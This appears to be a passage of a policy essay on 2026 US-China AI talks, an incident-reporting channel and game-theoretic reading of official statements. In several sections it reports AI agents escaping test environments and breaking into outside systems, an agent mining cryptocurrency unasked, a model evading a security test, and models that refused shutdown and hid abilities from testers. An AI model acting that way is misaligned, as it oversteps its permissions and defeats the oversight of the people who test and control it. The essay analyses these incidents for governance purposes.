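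Bessent named actions in the speech, but they concern sharing methods and information rather than limiting development. He also told his audience to have "no illusions" about the two countries' differences. China's public summary of the dialogue did not list the areas of work he described, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). His account therefore shows what Washington expected to discuss, and Beijing may have had other priorities.

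The same month, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theoretical journal, published a much starker warning in an essay on the practical challenges of governing AI globally. According to the essay, the most advanced models already show signs of slipping out of human constraints, and an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves, could threaten humanity's survival. Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

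*Qiushi* is written largely for Party officials, so the essay was less obviously aimed at Washington than Xi's remarks at a summit. Its publication there suggests that the Party considers the danger a suitable subject for its own members. But a journal essay is not government policy, and foreigners read *Qiushi* too.

### The meeting in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Euronews reported that Trump argued regulation could hamper innovation.

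Other reports of the same meeting sound more cooperative. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. By the early hours of 20 November, Trump was saying he and Xi wanted to work together on safety rules, according to News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026).

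These positions are compatible, since a president can reject a global regulator and still want a few rules shared with his main rival. But "minimum guardrails" could mean anything from a hotline to a ban on certain experiments. A Chinese official who heard both messages would have learned that Trump preferred bilateral rules to global ones, but not which rules he would accept.

Bessent gave the most specific account of an agreed rule. In a television interview on 20 November, he said Trump and Xi had agreed that people "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This is much broader than Biden and Xi's statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

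The rule's scope is uncertain because Bessent described it in different ways. He referred to "any military decisions", but also to not letting AI act autonomously in "major military actions" and to having a person involved before a major operation is launched. If a general ordered an attack and an AI system then picked the targets without asking anyone, that would satisfy a rule about launching operations but break a rule about every military decision.

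"Involved" is also weaker than "control". An officer who approves hundreds of machine recommendations an hour is involved in each decision but may not be judging any of them. As of 28 November, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to Udinmwen (2026) in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Bessent said that competition would not affect the understanding. In the same interview, he argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. A Chinese listener would have heard a limited reassurance about weapons and a promise that the United States would keep competing.

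### Whether the November exchange took place

It is unclear whether the dialogue due in November met separately from the leaders' summit. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments had not announced a separate date for it. Bessent's account of the trip, as AsiaOne reported it, included the military understanding but no session of the dialogue.

The leaders' meeting may itself have been the promised exchange. Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interpreted the White House's reference to a "next exchange" as meaning that meeting, and Bessent had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue. If so, the exchange took place on 19 November, and its reported results were the military understanding and the unspecified guardrails.

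If the governments instead meant a working session of officials, there is no public sign that one produced anything. The difference matters because two presidents with trade, oil shipments and AI on their agenda cannot compare testing methods in detail. The experts at the Brookings event had hoped that the November meeting would make the talks regular and structured, and create a way to communicate about fast-moving incidents that cross borders. Nothing reported from Shenzhen shows that it did either. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

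### Which incidents the channel covers

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the incident channel to the Cold War "red telephone", the direct link that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 after the Cuban missile crisis. In 1971 they agreed on when to use it. Each promised to tell the other at once about any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon, and to give notice of certain missile launches.

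The American and Chinese governments have published no comparable list for AI. According to EconoTimes, they also have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after receiving an alert. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

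A case from June 2026 shows why the threshold is hard to set. During an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of OpenAI's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached records about individual patients.

If the service had been Chinese, Beijing would probably have wanted to know immediately that the intruder was a company's model and that no American agency had sent it. A channel reserved for disasters would not have carried that message, because the intrusion did little apparent harm. Widening the channel to cover every unauthorised action by an AI system would have let the message through, along with many trivial reports.

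Bessent spoke of each country reporting incidents involving its own models, but companies build most of the leading American ones. The channel would therefore depend on those companies telling the US government about incidents quickly. Neither government's September text mentions a duty for companies to do so.

An undefined threshold also makes silence hard to interpret. Suppose Washington thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that China has had a serious AI incident this month, and then receives no alert. If China reports every serious incident, the chance falls to zero. If China reports half of them, it falls to about 5 per cent (0.05/0.95), and if China reports none, it stays at 10 per cent. An agreed list would help Washington judge which case applied, provided it believed that China would keep to the list.

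### What "control" and "super intelligence" mean

Trump uses "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general, not only for the far more capable systems that researchers call superintelligence. Prokerala reports that he considers the name "much more accurate" because "artificial" makes the intelligence sound "fake".

The American name for the dialogue is therefore misleading. An "SI incident" could be a fault in an ordinary chatbot or something only an extremely capable system could cause. According to BigGo Finance, Trump said after the Shenzhen meeting that he and Xi had discussed superintelligence with strong interest but had not gone into a specific definition. It is unclear whether they talked about current AI or about systems that might one day overpower their makers.

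Translation adds to the confusion. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so it covers accidents as well as attacks. English-language reports described Xi's proposal in Shenzhen sometimes as cooperation on safety and sometimes as action on security risks. An American official might associate "safety" with faulty models and "security" with hackers or spies.

Officials have also used similar language about control for quite different problems.

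| What officials asked for or discussed | Who raised it | What it would guard against |
|---|---|---|
| **AI that stays under human control** | Xi, September and November 2026 | Unspecified; it could cover any of the problems below |
| **People involved in military decisions** | Bessent, November 2026 | A government that lets AI start or run an attack |
| **A response to agents that nobody can control** | Bessent, September 2026 | Systems that act against their operators' wishes |
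| **Joint prevention of misuse and abuse** | Xi, September 2026 | People who use AI to do harm |

Progress on one of these problems may do nothing for another. If both armies required an officer to approve every strike, a model could still copy itself out of a company's laboratory. A government could also give a model authority to fire, even if laboratories kept perfect control of their models. Washington and Beijing could therefore announce that they agree on "human control" without having agreed on anything about the kind of accident that *Qiushi* described.

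Both governments have described that kind of accident more precisely in domestic documents. In September 2024 China's national committee for cybersecurity standards published an AI Safety Governance Framework. Its list of risks included systems that obtain resources on their own, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. An executive order that Biden signed in October 2023 covered powerful models that might evade human control "through means of deception or obfuscation", but Trump revoked it in January 2025.

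The two descriptions are similar enough to suggest that specialists in both countries could agree on a definition. Scholars at Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have worked on a shared glossary of AI terms. Officials could start from that work, but the two governments would still have to adopt the same definition and apply it to the incident channel.

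## Whether the American and Chinese statements meet the conditions

American and Chinese officials have both said that people must stay in control of AI. The models and experiments on cheap talk suggest five questions for judging how much either government should learn from the other's statements.

| Question | Why the answer matters |
|---|---|
| **Would a government bent on racing say the same?** | If so, the hearer can't tell which kind of government it faces |
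| **Would the hearer act differently if it believed the statement?** | A hearer that would race anyway, or hold back anyway, has no use for it |
| **Do both sides think they know where the danger begins?** | If they don't, each gains by leaving the restraint to the other |
| **Does the statement name something the hearer can later observe?** | If so, breaking the promise can cost the speaker its reputation |
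| **Which other audiences is it for?** | Voters, allies or firms can make a speaker more honest or less |

A statement can be useful without meeting every condition. Two governments both gain by agreeing on which office to call after an accident, even though a government racing to develop AI would agree to the same thing. Promises of restraint are harder to believe, because the speaker could gain by breaking them.

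### How far a statement should move belief

A government is cautious if it would hold back whenever it expected its rival to do so, and racing if it would press on regardless. In this example, the hearer thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that its rival is cautious, and 90 per cent of cautious governments and 70 per cent of racing ones would say that AI must stay under human control. All the figures in this example are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

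Of 100 possible rivals, 30 would be cautious and 70 would be racing. The statement would be made by 27 of the cautious governments and 49 of the racing ones. Since 27 of these 76 governments are cautious, hearing the statement should raise the hearer's belief that its rival is cautious from 30 per cent to only about 36 per cent. If just 20 per cent of racing governments would make the statement, 27 of the 41 governments making it would be cautious, and the hearer's belief should rise to about 66 per cent.

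| Cautious governments that would say it | Racing governments that would say it | Belief after hearing it | Belief if the rival declines to say it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 30% | 30% |
| 90% | 70% | 36% | 13% |
| 90% | 20% | 66% | 5% |
| 60% | 20% | 56% | 18% |

A statement that many cautious governments would avoid, as in the last row, can still be more informative than a phrase that nearly everyone uses. When a phrase is common, the hearer learns more from a refusal to use it than from its use. In the second row, making the statement raises belief by less than 6 points, while declining to make it lowers belief by more than 17.

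Xi's call for AI to stay under human control probably belongs near the second row. It contains no limit or date, and a government determined to win the AI race would also want to control its AI systems.

Even if Xi meant it, China might still not be cautious in this sense, because a government can fear losing control of AI but fear losing the race more. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese company DeepSeek, who expects AI to match his own specialist skills within a year. He keeps working on it because other companies would build the same systems if he stopped. Liu speaks only for himself, but a government could reason the same way.

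### What each side gains from its warnings

A biased speaker is most believable when it says something against its interest, so a hearer needs to know what each side wants. China is behind the United States in AI. A speaker at an event recorded in Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security* put the American lead at six to nine months. The speaker thought it could be about 18 months without distillation, in which developers train a model on the outputs of a stronger one. *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026) puts China's computing power at about one-seventh of America's. A trailing government gains if the leader slows down, so Washington has reason to discount Chinese warnings of grave danger.

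But China would not gain from every kind of slowdown. If both countries stopped where they are, America would stay ahead. In an essay on 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, called for the most advanced AI work to slow worldwide, which he said would require cooperation with China. In the same essay he proposed measures to restrict China's progress. He expected them to widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five years, according to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

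China's foreign ministry responded by condemning "fearmongering", and Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026). In The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American firms. These reactions do not show whether Beijing would accept restraint on better terms, because even a cautious government would reject a pause that came with measures to weaken it.

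America has the opposite interest. Limits on the most advanced work would bind America first because it leads, and an official who admits the danger gives an argument to Americans who want regulation. Trump's dismissals are therefore poor evidence that the danger is small.

They are somewhat better evidence of what he intends. If declaring that America will race makes China race harder, a cautious president has reason not to say so. This inference fails if Trump thinks toughness will make China give up, because he would then want to sound determined whatever he planned.

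American officials warn about some dangers, but these warnings can also serve American interests. After the May summit, Bessent said the two countries would work on keeping powerful models away from non-state groups. Rules to prevent such groups from getting these models would mainly affect China, because almost all Chinese models are open-source, so anyone can download and modify them. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, expect Beijing to see pressure against open models as a way to hold China back.

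Chinese officials emphasise the danger from American models. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September that advanced models from Anthropic and OpenAI could threaten China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Warnings that go against the speaker's interest

Some remarks by China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, are harder to explain as bargaining. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) criticises the safety mechanisms of closed models because outsiders struggle to audit them, a criticism that suits China. But it also criticises open models, because users can weaken or remove their safety mechanisms and developers cannot repair every copy. This second criticism could hurt Chinese companies, which rely on open models to win users abroad.

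The criticism is also not new. Sheehan and Singer (2025) found in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* that the previous version contained the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open models, which the government had generally supported until then.

Xue Lan, who heads the Chinese state's expert committee on AI, came closer to addressing loss of control when he told state media that models should not be allowed to improve themselves continuously without human involvement. Such a rule would bind Chinese laboratories, which *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* describes as no less focused than American ones on building superintelligence.

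Xue's opinion as an adviser is not law, and a trailing country might give up little by opposing AI self-improvement if its rival is likely to master it first. But China may not be far behind. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke 2026) cites an argument by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab that China is further along in AI self-improvement than many in the West realise, partly because its researchers use different terms for it. If Qian is right, China would give up more under Xue's rule, and his support for it is stronger evidence of concern.

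Eric Xu, the rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to encounter the risks Americans were discussing, and said that Chinese developers might need to speed up to "feel the risks". Someone trying to persuade America to slow down would not choose that message, so it is probably a sincere view from industry.

In the United States, the warnings that most clearly go against the speaker's interest come from AI companies and their staff, since people who sell a product usually lose something by calling it dangerous. According to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, signed a statement that development might outrun people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the American government to support an international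 effort.

The American companies that warn about loss of control may also gain from doing so. Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*, published by the British think tank Chatham House, argues that Anthropic's warning should be taken seriously but not used as cover for entrenching American laboratories or escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, points out that the testing and verification rules Anthropic and OpenAI propose would be easiest for a few well-funded companies to meet. A Chinese official could reasonably believe the companies' reports of accidents and still distrust the remedies they propose.

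### Who else is listening

Sheehan and Singer asked whether Chinese officials wrote the 2025 framework mainly for foreigners or for people at home. They thought readers should treat a framework written for foreigners first as diplomacy, while one written for domestic regulators and companies was more likely to reflect what Chinese officials believed and planned.

They judged the audience to be mainly domestic. TC260 published the framework at a Chinese cybersecurity event instead of waiting a week for the United Nations General Assembly, and the first version had already led to domestic standards.

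The 2026 version also came out at the opening of China's national cybersecurity week, on 14 September, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Thorbecke thinks the framework's English text was clearly meant for Western readers. But both earlier versions also had an official English translation, so having an English text does not alone show that the intended audience has changed.

A domestic audience can keep a speaker honest, as in Farrell and Gibbons's model. Chinese regulators and companies use the framework to decide which safeguards to build, so an invented danger would waste their effort. The framework is weaker evidence than a private document would be, because its drafters know that foreign governments read it.

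Messages to domestic readers can also be less reassuring than diplomatic statements. In the essay about American models, Chen accused "hostile forces" of using AI to spread political rumours and did not mention talks with America. Chinese officials seem to fear both losing control of AI and facing a rival armed with it, and the second fear gives them a reason to race.

Xi's remark at the White House had many audiences. Roytburg notes that it closely echoed speeches to the United Nations Security Council the day before, in which the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and Pakistan's foreign minister both called for human control. In July China had launched an international AI organisation with 28 other countries, which it presents to developing nations as an alternative to dominance by a few American companies. Xi could therefore gain support abroad from a promise of human control even if no American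 believed him.

On the same day, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Yet Bessent had just proposed that the two governments notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. If Trump's public remarks were mainly for American voters and investors, Chinese officials would learn more from Bessent's proposal. Katagiri and Min likewise found that private statements affected the White House more than public ones during the Berlin crisis. But Trump could overrule Bessent.

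### Whether belief would change what either side does

In one example from Roussel and colleagues' model, a state should pause if it thinks its rival is at least 48 per cent likely to pause. If cautious rivals pause and racing ones don't, a statement that raises the hearer's belief that its rival is cautious from 30 to 66 per cent would change the hearer's decision. A statement that raises that belief only to 36 per cent could change the decision only if the hearer's threshold were between 30 and 36 per cent.

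Trump has repeatedly said that the country that leads in AI "wins". If he means that nothing else matters much, no Chinese assurance could persuade him to hold back. His government has agreed to talks and an incident channel, but neither requires it to give up any of its lead, so these steps don't show that he would respond to Chinese restraint.

Some Chinese experts say China is willing to cooperate under certain conditions. During Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued that cooperation had to be reciprocal and limited to high-risk issues, including loss of control. She added that China would not accept being "folded passively" into rules that America alone had defined, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. A cautious government in a stag hunt would take much the same position, but so might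 a racing government that expected America to refuse the conditions. America could learn which kind of government it faced by meeting some of the conditions and seeing whether China responded.

Biden and Xi's statement on nuclear weapons was easy to believe because neither side had to rely on it. MacCarthy and Schonander say the two governments negotiated when and where to announce it, but not whether to follow the policy, because each had its own reasons to adopt it. AI Safety in China credits the 2024 talks in Geneva with producing the statement. Both accounts can be right if the talks led the two governments to announce together what each already intended to do.

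Neither government claims to know where the danger of losing control begins, and experiments suggest that promises of restraint are weak when the threshold for danger is uncertain. TC260 asks whether self-improving AI could outpace human foresight and control, and recommends vigilance, but does not say at what point work should stop. Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has said that scientists have no practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough.

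Proposals for the dialogue differ on how soon to look for such a point. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants agreements that would put some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. MacCarthy and Schonander think this asks for too much too soon. They would have technical experts from the two sides compare how they test models, and would leave red lines until the two sides trust each other more. If the comparison narrowed the range of plausible danger points, later promises of restraint would also be easier to keep.

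### What the other side could check

The American and Chinese statements differ greatly in how easily a rival could detect a breach.

| Statement | What the rival could later observe |
|---|---|
| **AI stays under human control** | Nothing specific |
| **People take part in military decisions** | Very little, unless somebody leaks how an army chose its targets |
| **Each side reports serious incidents** | Whether a warning came before the incident became public |
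| **China includes loss of control in its safety framework** | The published text and any standards that follow, but not whether companies obey them |

The incident channel is the easiest to check, because each government will find out whether the other answers its calls. Thorbecke recalls that Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the 2023 dispute over a Chinese balloon.

A missing warning would not prove bad faith, because a government cannot warn its rival about an accident that its own companies have not found. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic revealed that its models had broken into other companies' systems during internal tests, and that this had gone unnoticed for months.

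### What the two governments have done

An American rule on access to AI chips took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month that the rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Chinese laboratories had been using data centres abroad to get access to chips they could not import. Analysts told CNA that new American chip curbs could test the two countries' fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

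The United States would want such a rule if it were racing, but it might also want one if it were cautious, because a longer lead would let American companies slow down without falling behind. This argument is part of Amodei's case for restricting China. The rule is therefore weak evidence of whether the United States is racing or cautious. It does give Beijing a reason to keep racing, since China can't expect easier access to chips in return for friendlier talks.

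The American government asks more of companies on testing than it did a year ago, but still not much. In June Trump issued an executive order calling on companies to submit models for 30 days of safety testing before general release. Participation is voluntary, and lobbyists had reportedly persuaded the government to reduce the period from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A test before release need not delay the training of the next model, so a racing government could easily accept this policy, as it could accept a very short halt in Kydd's model.

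Two other American measures that month are hard to read as restraint. On 5 June the government told its agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. A week later it ordered Anthropic to restrict foreign access to two advanced models, Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic withdrew Fable from public use. The government has since lifted the controls on Fable but still limits the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. The order delayed an American product, but its purpose was to control who could use the technology, and it did not stop Anthropic from developing more models.

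China's frameworks are not binding, but they have led to more specific measures. Within four months of the first framework, TC260 drafted a plan for the technical standards needed to carry it out. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, are now in force. Ten days after the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. In May 2026 China's internet regulator issued joint guidelines for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Under the guidelines, developers must become better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents, and users should keep the final say over what agents decide.

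Chinese policy still leaves companies much freedom. Beijing has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates, though Chinese standards allow outside safety assessments. TC260 gives first priority to promoting innovation and lists foreign export controls among the risks to AI safety, so its framework also supports China's position in the dispute over chips. Sheehan and Singer concluded in 2025 that Beijing gave development more weight than risk in both rhetoric and practice.

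On balance, the Chinese measures are good evidence that officials take loss of control seriously. TC260 describes models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers and broke out of test environments, and Chinese agencies are writing rules about such behaviour. But a racing government would also want to be able to stop an AI agent that doesn't follow instructions, and the Communist Party has its own reasons to dislike any system that escapes its authority. Neither country has taken a public step that would be much worse for a racing government than for a cautious one.

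### Whether words have changed either side's course

If one government had changed its policy because of the other's statements, we would expect the change to follow those statements. Policy changes have mostly followed new models and accidents instead.

| Change | What came shortly before |
|---|---|
| **May 2026: Trump and Xi agree to restart official AI talks** | In April, Anthropic announces that Mythos has found unknown flaws in software |
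| **Summer 2026: American debate turns towards a slowdown** | In July, OpenAI's agents break out of a test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models |
| **September 2026: a Chinese internet regulator warns of "extreme loss of control"** | OpenAI reveals that thousands of its agents had escaped their test environment |
| **By September 2026: Beijing may stop making chip supplies a condition of AI talks** | Chinese laboratories release a series of strong models from April onwards |
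| **September 2026: the two governments agree on an incident channel** | Bessent proposes one, after the summer's accidents |

MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for restarting the talks. Anthropic gave selected partners access to the model to repair their own systems, which also let them judge its abilities for themselves, so the announcement was not cheap talk in the strict sense. The source for the possible change in China's position on chips is a government adviser quoted in *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*. The change may be only partial, since Roytburg reports that looser chip controls were still among Xi's main requests at the September summit.

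The timing of policy changes also gives reason to doubt that the statements had much effect. Xi's phrase about human control has barely changed since October 2023, while American policy moved from Biden's executive order to Trump's repeal of it, and then to voluntary testing. A constant message cannot by itself explain those shifts. American scorn for safety did not discourage China either. Vance mocked worries about AI safety in February 2025, and seven months later TC260 published a framework that covered catastrophic risks in more depth than before.

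The incident channel is the most plausible case of talk changing what both sides did. One government proposed it and the other accepted, which is how cheap talk should work when two sides want to coordinate. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University had suggested something similar three weeks earlier in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), so the idea may already have been welcome in Beijing. The accidents made the channel seem necessary, but the governments still needed to talk to agree on it.

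Some statements seem to have done harm. On 8 September American security agencies accused Chinese laboratories of systematically extracting data from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. China's commerce ministry defended the practice and threatened to retaliate if the United States punished the laboratories. Hopes for the AI talks faded after that exchange. Amodei's essay, four days later, gave Chinese state media a new reason to present talk of safety as a plot against China.

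### The dispute over sincerity

Sceptics can point out that each government's words match its interests and that its actions require little restraint. China worries that American safety talk is a pretext for preserving America's lead, and American officials allege that China sends spies to unofficial meetings between experts.

Seth Center, who led the American team in the earlier AI dialogue, adds that China's "heavily 'scripted' approach to diplomacy" does not suit a subject as new and changeable as AI. A script also makes talk less informative in the theory's sense. If delegates must read the same lines whatever their government privately believes, the other side can't learn those beliefs from what they say.

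Optimists reply that China has been too consistent to be merely posturing. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), collects a dozen examples. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations said that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments", and in 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" between countries.

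Consistent statements are weaker evidence when they are not independent. In the earlier example, one statement raised belief from 30 to 36 per cent. Ten such statements would raise it to about 84 per cent if they were independent. But officials who have settled on a line tend to repeat it, and in the extreme case ten repetitions are no stronger evidence than one statement. Several of MIRI's examples also come from scientists, including Yi Zeng, who signed a 2023 call to pause large AI experiments. These examples show real concern among people who advise the Chinese government, but those people do not decide whether it will race.

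Thorbecke offers a better argument for sincerity, which is that Xi has a selfish interest in maintaining order. On this view, Beijing fears uncontrolled AI for the same reason it fears other threats to its authority, and Americans can believe that fear is real without trusting Beijing's goodwill. China has also had its own accidents. Alibaba revealed in 2025 that one of its coding agents had mined cryptocurrency without being told to, and in 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the company Moonshot, got around the restrictions of a security test.

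A sceptic could still argue that a government can fear disorder at home and race its rival on AI. Xiao sees a contradiction on both sides. She writes that Washington wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and that Beijing asks for substantive technical talks but has not published an agenda for them.

Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University thinks the leaders do not need to settle any of this. In her view, Trump and Xi only had to acknowledge that AI threatens both countries, which would give officials the political space to meet and exchange information without appearing weak at home. This modest claim is about how the statements affect people other than the two presidents, so it could be true even if neither president believed the other. A sceptic would expect that space to disappear quickly, since Trump kept dismissing new guardrails in public during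 the September summit.

Others expect talk to achieve little until something goes badly wrong. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said before the summit that firm joint steps "might also need some accident or crisis". Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress on global rules may become politically possible only in a crisis.

The accidents of 2026 give this view some support. After the Hugging Face break-in, investigators used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai to help analyse what OpenAI's agents had done. But a crisis could also push the two governments apart if one of them mistook a technical failure for an attack. If the agents had broken into a Chinese ministry's systems instead, they could have caused a confrontation.

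MacCarthy and Schonander want each side to share what it knows about testing and containing models, and to adopt precautions for its own reasons, whether or not the other does the same. Neither side would then have to judge whether the other's promises were sincere. But this plan leaves out any precaution that a government would take only if its rival did too, and a pause in the most dangerous work is probably one of those.

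Sharing knowledge also requires trust. Former American officials told the South China Morning Post that AI talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (Chow 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). This gives Beijing as good a reason to say little as it gives Washington to attend. Chinese experts are more likely to speak frankly about their failures if they learn something useful about American ones in return.
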